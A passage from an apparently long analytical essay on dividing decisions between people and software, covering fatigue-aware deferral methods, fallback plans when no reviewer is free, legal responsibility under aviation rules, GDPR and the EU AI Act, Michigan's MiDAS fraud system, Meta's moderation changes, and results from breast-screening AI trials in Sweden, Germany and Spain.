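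Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway's breast screening programme. Radiologists flagged mammograms less often later in a batch, and both correct and false flags became less common. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dr. Lourenco suggested that less experienced radiologists have to read images more deliberately, which might explain why the time of day affects them more. A manager therefore can't assume that every reviewer's performance declines in the same way over a shift.

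Two methods published in 2026 let the referral rule change with the reviewer's condition. In the one by Mou and colleagues, a program learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session and also receives the results of any recent referrals that someone has checked. It refers more cases when the reviewer is doing well and fewer when accuracy drops. In tests on sorting small photographs, it beat ordinary learning to defer by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. These tests used simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people over a session. When the researchers replayed those people's actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been chance.

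Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern. Withholding the results of recent referrals reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so a hospital whose radiologists' performance reliably drops at the same hour might get much of the benefit from a better timetable. Recent results mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that counts how many cases the person has already handled. Each referral tires the reviewer a little, so sending a fairly hard case now can make them less accurate on a harder one later, and the program learns to hold some cases back. The operator sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for the person. The method did better than earlier ones on four sets of images, but the reviewers were simulated. Their accuracy rose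 briefly, then fell with every further case and recovered only before the next session, so a lunch break would make no difference in the simulation. The radiologists who read mammograms in the afternoon don't fit that pattern.

Neither group has tried its method on working reviewers. Mou and colleagues say their method needs testing with real clinicians and moderators before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions. They also warn that employers could use reviewers' accuracy records to monitor staff. A program that stops sending cases to a tired reviewer gets no evidence of recovery, so it would have to send a case occasionally to check.

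Such methods would refer fewer cases to people as they tire, which seems useful in a surge. But whatever caused the surge may also have made the machine's confidence estimates unreliable, and the system would then be relying on those estimates to give the machine more cases.

### When nobody is free

Designers have to decide what happens to a hard case when no reviewer is available. The case can wait, the machine can stop safely, or the machine can decide alone.

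An X-ray from a routine check-up can wait until tomorrow, but a platform must either show or hide a doubtful post while it is in the queue. If the queue is two days long, that temporary choice may matter more than the final ruling. Taking the oldest case first is simple and looks fair, but during a surge it can leave a credible threat behind thousands of doubtful jokes. Reviewers could instead start with the cases where delay or error would do the most harm, and set a maximum wait so that minor cases still get reviewed.

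Stopping safely is the usual fallback for robotaxis. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. This assumes the car has somewhere to pull over and can get there without help. One stopped car does little harm, but dozens stopping at once during a blackout can block a street. An aircraft has to keep flying, so under the manufacturers' plan the automation would hold it steady until the sleeping pilot could take over. Emergency Autoland goes further and lands a light aircraft by itself.

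Letting the machine decide makes most sense when errors do little harm or are easy to reverse. On the day when referrals doubled to 10,000, the 84 reviewers could handle 5,040, and the software could settle the 4,960 on which it was most confident. If it were wrong on 8% of these and reviewers on 2%, it would make about 300 more errors than they would. A platform might reasonably accept that for borderline jokes to avoid a backlog lasting months, but a court could not accept it for prison sentences. The extra errors are easy to overlook because the queue looks normal. The organisation should mark these cases so that reviewers can check them when the surge is over.

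An operator can also cut the number of new cases. As the San Francisco power cut went on, Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. By then city officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. The company could have set a trigger in advance, such as refusing new rides in an area once cars there were waiting more than two minutes for an assistant.

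## Responsibility and the right to have a person decide

When no reviewer is free and a machine decides a hard case alone, somebody still has to be responsible for the result. Aviation mostly settled who that is long ago, but governments, lenders and social media companies are still working on it.

### Who answers for a flight

A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and gives that pilot final authority over it. The wording stayed the same for decades while automation took over most of the steering. According to *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), courts have consistently relied on the regulation to decide who is liable.

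The regulation also gives the captain power to match the responsibility. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The captain of US Airways 1549 turned down the runways the controller offered, and nobody could overrule him.

Manufacturers and airlines have duties too. A manufacturer must show the regulator that a new type of aircraft meets the design standards before airlines may carry passengers in it. Since 2013 the US standards for airliners have also covered how crews and equipment work together. Cockpit systems must behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help pilots deal with their own errors. The airline must train its pilots under a programme that the regulator has approved.

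Under the international rules for civil aviation, accident investigators work to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies and witnesses less reason to withhold information.

These parties can change different things after an accident. Disciplining a captain who survives affects one pilot. An airline can retrain all its crews, a manufacturer can redesign a part, and a regulator can order the new part onto every aircraft of the type. About three months after Air France 447 crashed, before anyone had found the flight recorders, the European regulator ordered airlines to replace speed probes of the kind that had iced up. The order did not depend on whether the pilots had made mistakes.

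### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and in her comparison the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error. The operators had shut off emergency pumps, but they were relying on misleading instruments. The clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing problems for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Press coverage of Air France 447 followed a similar pattern. A typical CNN story led with the pilots' failure to understand the situation. It did not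 mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and that airlines had begun replacing the probes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish argues that certification makes this outcome likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then fails, the person is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. She concludes that no certification covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot. That is too strong for airliners, because the guidance she cites is for small aeroplanes and newer airliner standards do cover the interaction. But those standards came too late for the A330, and Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would respond within three seconds was much like the reasoning she criticises.

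Aviation investigators mostly do not treat the crew as a crumple zone. The French report on Air France 447 listed the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the pilots' training among the causes, and the NTSB faulted Boeing's documentation as well as the crew of Asiana 214. In 2021 a Paris appeal court ordered Airbus and Air France to stand trial for involuntary manslaughter, after investigating judges had dropped the case. The trial court acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found no certain link between their negligence and the deaths. The case then went to appeal. The pattern Elish describes is much clearer in headlines, and she says she is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

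Her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25, helps explain the difference. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the machine, partly because almost two years passed between the first overdose and the first public reports, and by then inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. People seem to blame the nearest person when an accident is sudden and public and nobody has investigated it yet. Aviation has flight recorders and a permanent body of investigators, who can spend three years on a report.

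Other fields have less protection of this kind. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Within days the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency. Investigators then found that Uber's software had failed to identify the victim as a pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was controlling the car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

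The safety driver was partly to blame, since she appears to have been streaming a television programme. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, watching a machine that rarely fails, and the company controlled the software, the brakes and the design of her job. An airline captain's responsibility is easier to defend because the captain has training, authority and a co-pilot.

### When a score counts as a decision

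When a computer refuses someone a loan, there is no equivalent of an aircraft captain to hold responsible, but European law gives the applicant certain rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The National Law Review describes it as a ban with exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if the person consents, a contract requires it or a law allows it. If it relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

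A company could try to use the word "solely" in the article as a loophole by having an employee click "approve" on every result and saying that a person had decided. Europe's data protection authorities reject this in their guidance and require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's highest court closed a related loophole in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score, and the agency would not explain the calculation in detail. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. Under that argument, she would have had nobody to ask, since the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA had supposedly made no decision.

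The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The test is therefore how much the machine's output influences the result, however many people handle the file afterwards.

A high rate of agreement doesn't settle whether a loan officer relies "strongly" on a score, because a careful officer would also agree with an accurate score nearly every time. Checking whether anyone noticed when the score was wrong would tell us more. Planted test cases, like those airports use on baggage screeners, could show this, but the ruling doesn't require them.

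The European Commission has proposed amendments to Article 22 that would turn a prohibition into a conditional permission, according to EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups. An organisation could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. EDRi fears that human intervention would then become a formality. The member states seem less keen on the change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop it. Governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks will start once the European Parliament has settled its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

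### A duty to make oversight possible

Article 22 protects a person after a machine has made a decision about them, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, to the design of the system. Companies that build "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

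The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and the administration of justice, so it covers the courts that Wu had in mind. The duty was due to take effect for these uses in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates no longer depend on when the standards appear.

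The duty does not apply to systems already in use before those dates unless their makers change the design significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU's aviation rule-makers must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components.

Article 14 could help prevent moral crumple zones, since it puts a duty on the company that designs the system. But it could also create them, because an organisation that gives a named employee the job of oversight then has someone to blame. The employee will deserve the blame only if the organisation also gave them time and information and really allowed them to say no.

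### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, the unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS, which compared what people on benefits had reported with what their employers had reported. Where the figures did not match, the software could decide by itself that the person had committed fraud.

Some of the mismatches arose because the software could spread a person's earnings evenly across a three-month period. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week period, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging gives $500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden wages in every week on benefits.

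The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the software could treat their silence as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount on top of repayment, so a $1,000 discrepancy became a $5,000 debt before interest. People had 30 days to appeal, but many first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

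The agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015, after people had begun to sue, and later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud cases from those two years. The software alone had decided about 40,000 of them, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,600 or so, and 44% of those were wrong.

A hearing before a decision would have caught many of these errors, because a claimant could have explained the dates in a sentence. But even with staff involved, 44% of the fraud accusations were wrong, so a human step is not always a meaningful check. The staff were working with accusations that the software had already made. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much they helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

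The appeals process could not make up for this. It reviewed cases one at a time, and only for people who appealed, while a single faulty assumption was producing tens of thousands of errors. Michigan had no equivalent of the order to replace the speed probes, and no independent body whose job was to look for the common cause.

The state refunded about $21 million. A 2016 law bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has found a discrepancy. An employee must now examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. In 2022 Michigan's highest court let the victims sue the state for damages, and a $20 million settlement followed, by which time some people had waited nearly ten years.

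Article 22 would now restrict a European agency with a similar system, unless a national law authorised the decisions and provided safeguards. The AI Act lists software used to reclaim public benefits as high-risk. But if the agency was using the system before December 2027 and did not redesign it, the Act's oversight requirements in Article 14 would not apply to it until August 2030.

### Appeals on social media

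Content moderation, the main case in Wu's essay, produces far more decisions than any benefits agency. When Wu wrote in 2019, Facebook already let people appeal to a human reviewer and had about 15,000 reviewers, mostly contractors in call centres around the world.

Wu also mentions that in 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after a public outcry. Most people whose posts disappear can't raise an outcry. Facebook's answer was a review board, which was still a plan when Wu wrote. This became the Oversight Board, which began work in late 2020. Its rulings on posts bind Meta, Facebook's parent company, but Meta may reject its policy recommendations.

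The board can hear almost none of the appeals it receives. Users sent it nearly 400,000 in 2023, and it issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. In January 2025 Meta said it had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in ten of those removals might be mistakes. Even at one million removals a day, that would mean 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes.

So the board is no remedy for most individuals. It has its effect by changing the rules, like the Supreme Court appeals that Wu took as a model. One of its first cases concerned an Instagram post for a Brazilian breast cancer campaign, which the software had removed as nudity. The board asked for better detection of such images, and Meta later changed its software to send more of them to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The ruling thus changed which cases are treated as routine and which as hard,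 and no single appeal could have done that.

Meta moved that line much further in January 2025. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and limited automatic scanning to illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For lesser violations, it now generally waits for a user to complain. It also raised the level of confidence required before its software removes a post, began using language models as a second check, and promised more staff for appeals.

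In a hybrid decision system, a higher threshold usually sends more cases to people. Under Meta's changes, doubtful posts mostly stay up instead, and a person reviews one only if somebody objects. Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States fell by about half within a few months, while bullying and violent content became slightly more common. These figures can't include harm that nobody reported. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure.

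Users in the EU have somewhat stronger rights. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must let people contest its moderation decisions, and qualified staff must supervise its handling of complaints, so software may not settle them alone. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, though its ruling does not bind the platform. In January 2026 the Oversight Board took its first case about a permanently disabled account, a penalty that usually matters more to a user than losing one post.

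### Is a person's decision fairer?

Wu's case for human judges rests partly on research into how people respond to courts. Tom Tyler and others found that people who feel they had a voice and were treated with respect tend to accept a decision more readily, even when they lose. Wu infers that having a person decide may itself become a sign of fairness.

Tyler's finding is about how courts treat people and does not compare a judge with a machine, so it does not rule out Volokh's reply that people will accept software if it decides well. Wu concedes that people already trust Google Maps over a stranger's directions. Volokh's position has also grown stronger since 2019, when Wu objected that software could often explain how it had reached a result but not why. A current language model lets people talk for as long as they want, answers politely and writes out reasons for its answer, though those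 may not be what produced it.

Crootof cites a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman which found that people regard automated decisions as less legitimate, but not if the organisation notifies them or adds human oversight. This supports Wu only a little. If notification is enough, a human isn't essential. And if oversight reassures people whether or not it corrects anything, an organisation can gain their acceptance by hiring someone just to sign off on decisions.

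Wu warned that the worst hybrid would combine the "unthinking brutality" of software with a token human presence meant to appease the people subject to the system. He thought cost-cutting could produce this, as it has produced automated customer support. Two legal scholars he cites, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, doubt that even a genuine human presence is worthwhile. They argue that it might preserve public trust, but only by giving up the efficiency and uniformity that made the software attractive.

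Public acceptance is a weak reason to require a person, because the public can accept a bad system or reject a good one. Michigan's victims would have had little cause to complain if the machine had been right. Volokh is probably correct about small, factual disputes that the losing party can easily reopen.

A better reason for having a person decide is that somebody should have the power to depart from the rules and should answer for using it or failing to. Elish points out that society can't hold a machine to account in any way that serves justice. A captain can refuse a runway and explain the refusal afterwards. Wu's judge can refuse to let a murderer inherit and must give reasons that another court can examine. The argument is strongest for grave penalties, where Wu wants a person even if the machine is more accurate, and it fails if the person has the title without the power. An organisation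 can find out whether its reviewers have that power by checking how many minutes each appeal gets and what happens to the careers of reviewers who often overrule the machine.

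## Do divided systems get better results?

Clear responsibility doesn't make up for bad decisions, so a hybrid decision system also has to be judged by its results. That means comparing it with people doing all the work and with the machine doing all of it. Airlines can make neither comparison, since nobody runs a fleet of airliners without autopilots or without pilots. Hospitals can make both, and the best evidence so far comes from breast screening.

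### What falling accident rates show

Airliners have become much safer as they have become more automated. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal accident rate for jets in the past ten years is 60% lower than in the ten years before.

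Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) groups jets into four generations by the technology in their cockpits:

| Generation | Examples | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Comet, Boeing 707 | Early autopilots, with dials and gauges | 2.45 (ten years to about 1981) |
| 2, from 1964 | Early Boeing 747s, DC-10 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (ten years to about 2008) |
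| 3, from 1980 | Boeing 757, 737 MAX | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warnings | 0.14 (ten years to 2025) |
| 4, from 1988 | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 | Fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection | 0.04 (ten years to 2025) |

Only the last two rows cover the same decade. A fourth-generation jet has a fatal accident about once in 25 million flights, and a third-generation jet about once in 7 million. Airbus left out the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. The fourth-generation rate is based on only a handful of accidents, so adding one more would raise it noticeably.

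The autopilot can't be the reason for the differences between the rows, because every generation had one. Airbus credits other equipment, linking navigation displays, flight management systems and terrain warnings to an 87% drop, from the second generation to the third, in fatal accidents where a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. It links envelope protection to a 91% drop, from the third to the fourth, in fatal accidents where the crew loses control. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's path with the ground ahead and sounds an alarm. Terrain warnings and envelope protection both have a machine monitor a person, as Fitts's group recommended, so they are poor evidence for giving the machine the routine work and the person the hard cases.

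Even these attributions are uncertain, because much else changed at the same time. Engines became more reliable and regulation improved. In the 1980s airlines began to train crews to share work and question one another. Airlines also started to pool data on near misses. Airbus itself names regulation, training and safety culture as causes of the decline.

The generations also differ in ways that have little to do with the cockpit. Airbus counted three fatal accidents in 2025, all involving third-generation aircraft. One regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington. A 34-year-old freighter lost an engine on take-off, and a 32-year-old freighter ran off the runway and hit a vehicle. The third generation also includes the 737 MAX, so the older technology's accident record includes the two MCAS crashes.

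The gap between the third and fourth generations nearly disappears when similar aircraft are compared. The Boeing 737-600 to 737-900 series belongs to the third generation, and the original A320 family, which competes with it on similar routes, belongs to the fourth. According to Boeing's figures, over their whole service lives the 737s have had 0.08 fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft per million departures, and the A320 family has had 0.07. Envelope protection may still help, because the A320's record starts in 1988, about ten years before that of these 737s, and includes the years when crews were still learning to fly it. But envelope protection alone can't explain a threefold difference between generations. Both manufacturers also have a commercial interest in the comparison, and Airbus aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

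### Sweden's randomised trial

Breast screening suits a hybrid decision system because its cases are separate and nearly all are routine. In many European programmes two radiologists independently read every woman's X-rays, although only about six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer.

The first randomised trial of AI in a screening programme was MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scan without AI. In the other group, the AI first gave each scan a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the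 radiologists.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. That works out to 110 readings per 100 women, 45% fewer than the 200 needed when every scan has two readers. The measured reduction was 44.2%. Another review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it.

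Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused trouble and treating them does harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Screening missed these cancers or they grew quickly, and they tend to be more aggressive. A better screening method should leave fewer of them.

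Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group after two years of follow-up, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The difference could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly passed that test. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the trial was too small to settle either point.

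Sensitivity, the share of all the cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The sensitivity figure looks better than the drop in interval cancers alone would justify. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group, 76 more than the 262 in the control group, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group over the next two years. The other 65 or so, which also raise sensitivity, may be cancers that the next screening would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. The next round of screening should help to separate the two, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

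MASAI also made two changes at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each. The AI decided how many radiologists would read a scan, and it gave them marks to guide them. A single radiologist reading without marks would probably have found fewer cancers than two, so the marks may account for much of the gain.

A radiologist read every scan, and the AI decided only whether each case got one reader or two. This is a milder change than Wu's proposal for courts. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method. The trial did not measure whether radiologists who work this way get worse at reading scans without AI, as the Polish endoscopists may have at their own work.

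### Germany's tags and alerts

Germany's PRAIM study is larger but less controlled. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI system. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer or the usual one. A scan counted towards the AI group if at least one of them had used Vara's.

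The AI tagged 56.7% of the scans as normal, and the radiologist could see the tag before opening the scan. For the roughly 1.5% it rated most suspicious, the viewer showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then called such a scan normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. The other scans carried no tag and triggered no alert. Vara had set its thresholds to tag about 60% of scans and to trigger alerts on 1.5%. Under Chow's rule, the thresholds would instead have depended on the harm of a missed cancer and the effort of a reading.

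The alert appeared 2,233 times in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. The radiologists had made their own assessment before seeing the alert, and they rejected it more than half the time. Only follow-up can show how often they were right to reject it.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%. In the AI group they recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 38.3 in the control group.

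Those figures depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to get quickly through the scans tagged normal, then read the rest in their usual software. That software could zoom all four images together and made doubtful scans easier to discuss with colleagues who did not use Vara's viewer. The control group therefore ended up with more than its share of suspicious scans. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to replace their original analysis plan.

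Without adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. The new analysis gave most weight to radiologists who used both viewers about equally. It also passed a check in which a pretend treatment showed almost no effect, as it should. That is reassuring, but a randomised trial would not have had to rely on such a check. The study could not assign scans at random because the radiologists were free to choose how they worked.

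More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cancers would never spread. Their rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. PRAIM, like MASAI, may therefore have led to some unneeded diagnoses.

The normal tags seem to have changed how radiologists read scans. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert. Among the tagged scans, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans in the AI group (about one in 7,700) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (about one in 4,300). If the two sets of scans were alike, radiologists may be missing cancers in scans marked normal that they would have found without the tag. But there were few cancers in either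 group, and radiologists who noticed something odd may have switched viewers before reporting it, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern is still what one would expect from research on automation bias and rare targets.

This casts some doubt on the value of having a person glance at every scan. In PRAIM, two people still read each scan, and some of those readings may have been little more than a formality.

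### Scans that nobody reads

The harder test is to let the software clear scans by itself. Researchers have approached this in three ways, and radiologists still read the scans in all three as a safety measure.

Eisemann and colleagues reanalysed their data as if every scan the AI tagged normal had been reported as normal without a radiologist reading it. This would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those scans in the AI group, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, almost the same gain as in the original analysis. Recalls would have fallen by 15%, because radiologists had been calling back healthy women whose scans the AI rated normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%. In PRAIM, then, the alerts seem to account for most of the extra cancers found, and the sorting is mainly a way to save work.

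The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD is one of the few to compare two radiologists with both an AI alone and an AI paired with one radiologist, using scans from the same women. In each case, the readers picked out suspicious scans for a panel to discuss. The AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than the two radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more than the two radiologists, slightly better than the AI alone.

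The most direct test comes from Córdoba, Spain. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, put the scans of 31,301 women through two procedures side by side. In the standard one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and classified those scoring 1 to 7 as normal, with no human reading them. Two radiologists then read the rest with the AI's help.

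OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI cleared 19,917 scans by itself, and the number of readings fell by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI procedure still found more cancers than standard reading, 228 against 198. Of these cancers, 54 were found only by the AI procedure and 24 only by standard reading. The AI had cleared 11 of those 24 as low risk, and radiologists using the AI had seen the scans of the other 13 but missed the cancers.

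The software cleared the scans of 11 women whose cancers two radiologists found. About one in 1,800 of the scans it cleared had such a cancer, compared with about one in 47 of those it referred. Finding the 11 took radiologists nearly 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer. Radiologists in PRAIM took an average of 39 seconds to read a scan tagged normal, and at that rate each cancer would take about 39 hours to find. The true figure is probably higher, since nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis scans, which consist of many image slices and take longer to read. Whether 39 hours is too much depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time. In a country short of radiologists, they might find more cancers by screening more women.

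The procedure failed its own test on recalls, which the researchers had decided in advance should not rise by more than 5%. They rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. A scan that the AI clears can't lead to a recall, so all the extra recalls came from scans that radiologists read with the AI's help. The procedure recalled about six more healthy women for each additional cancer it found. Recalls rose only with ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, recalls and detection stayed about the same while the number of readings fell by about two thirds.

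Because standard reading went on in parallel, no woman in Córdoba depended on the AI alone. With this design, researchers can see which cancers the AI missed and radiologists caught, but not those that both missed, and they can't count interval cancers. The parallel reading also provided a continuous check on the AI, which a hospital would lose if it stopped reading low-risk scans. If a new scanner made cancers look slightly different, the hospital might not find out until women fell ill. Reading a random sample of cleared scans would give some warning, but with only one cancer in 1,800 scans, the sample would have to be large.

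### Judging together and dividing the cases

These results are more encouraging than the research on people and AI in general. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That second gap was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

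A person and an AI working together tended to be more accurate than either alone when the person was the more accurate of the two. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to lower accuracy. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. This is probably because the person made the final decision. Someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while someone who is bad at it overrules correct answers and accepts wrong ones.

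In nearly all these experiments, the AI gave an answer and a person then decided. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish this arrangement from combining the person's answer and the machine's by a formula, and from delegating each case to one or the other, as a hybrid decision system does. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the task beforehand into parts for the person and parts for the AI. Their average is therefore good evidence about a judge who reads a program's recommendation in every case, but very weak evidence about a court where software settles some cases and a judge settles others.

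When decisions are divided, the person never sees the cases the machine settles, which avoids the problem of giving a person the last word. The gain then depends on how well the system sorts cases between them. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right 92% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong on only 0.64% of cases, so a perfect sorter, which always chose whichever was right, would reach 99.4%. A sorter that chose at random would stay at 92%. Real sorters fall somewhere in between, depending on how well they predict who will be right.

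*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's prediction, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings. The prediction did not, on average, because the radiologists gave it too little weight and treated it as independent of their own impression, although both came from the same image. The paper concludes that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist using the AI.

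Sun and colleagues tested their system on a public set of readings from the same line of research. It did well only when it could send a radiologist the AI's opinion along with the case. Their use of a composite reader may explain why their result disagrees with that of Agarwal and colleagues, who found that single radiologists misjudge how much weight to give the AI's opinion. Averaging cancels many individual errors, perhaps including that one.

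In mammography, a test on past scans supports simply dividing the work between AI and radiologists. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes how researchers ran an earlier version of Vara's system on about 1.2 million examinations. The AI decided the scans it was confident about and referred the rest to radiologists, and the combination did better than either alone. A limitation of such tests is that if the AI found a scan suspicious and the radiologists at the time did not, nobody followed the woman up, so the researchers often can't tell whether the AI was right.

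The screening studies fit both lines of evidence fairly well. The AI reliably identifies the huge number of scans that are clearly normal, and a person adds little by reading them again. The remaining scans benefit from being read by both the AI and a radiologist, provided that the radiologist looks before the alert appears. Screening is well suited to divided work because the sorter needs to recognise only the scans that are very probably normal, which is far easier than predicting which of two readers will be right about a difficult scan.

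### When the machine is better at the hard cases

In all these trials the software took the easy scans and radiologists kept the difficult ones. That division, like Wu's proposal, is based on the assumption that people are better at hard cases. A study that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026 is the most direct challenge to that assumption so far.

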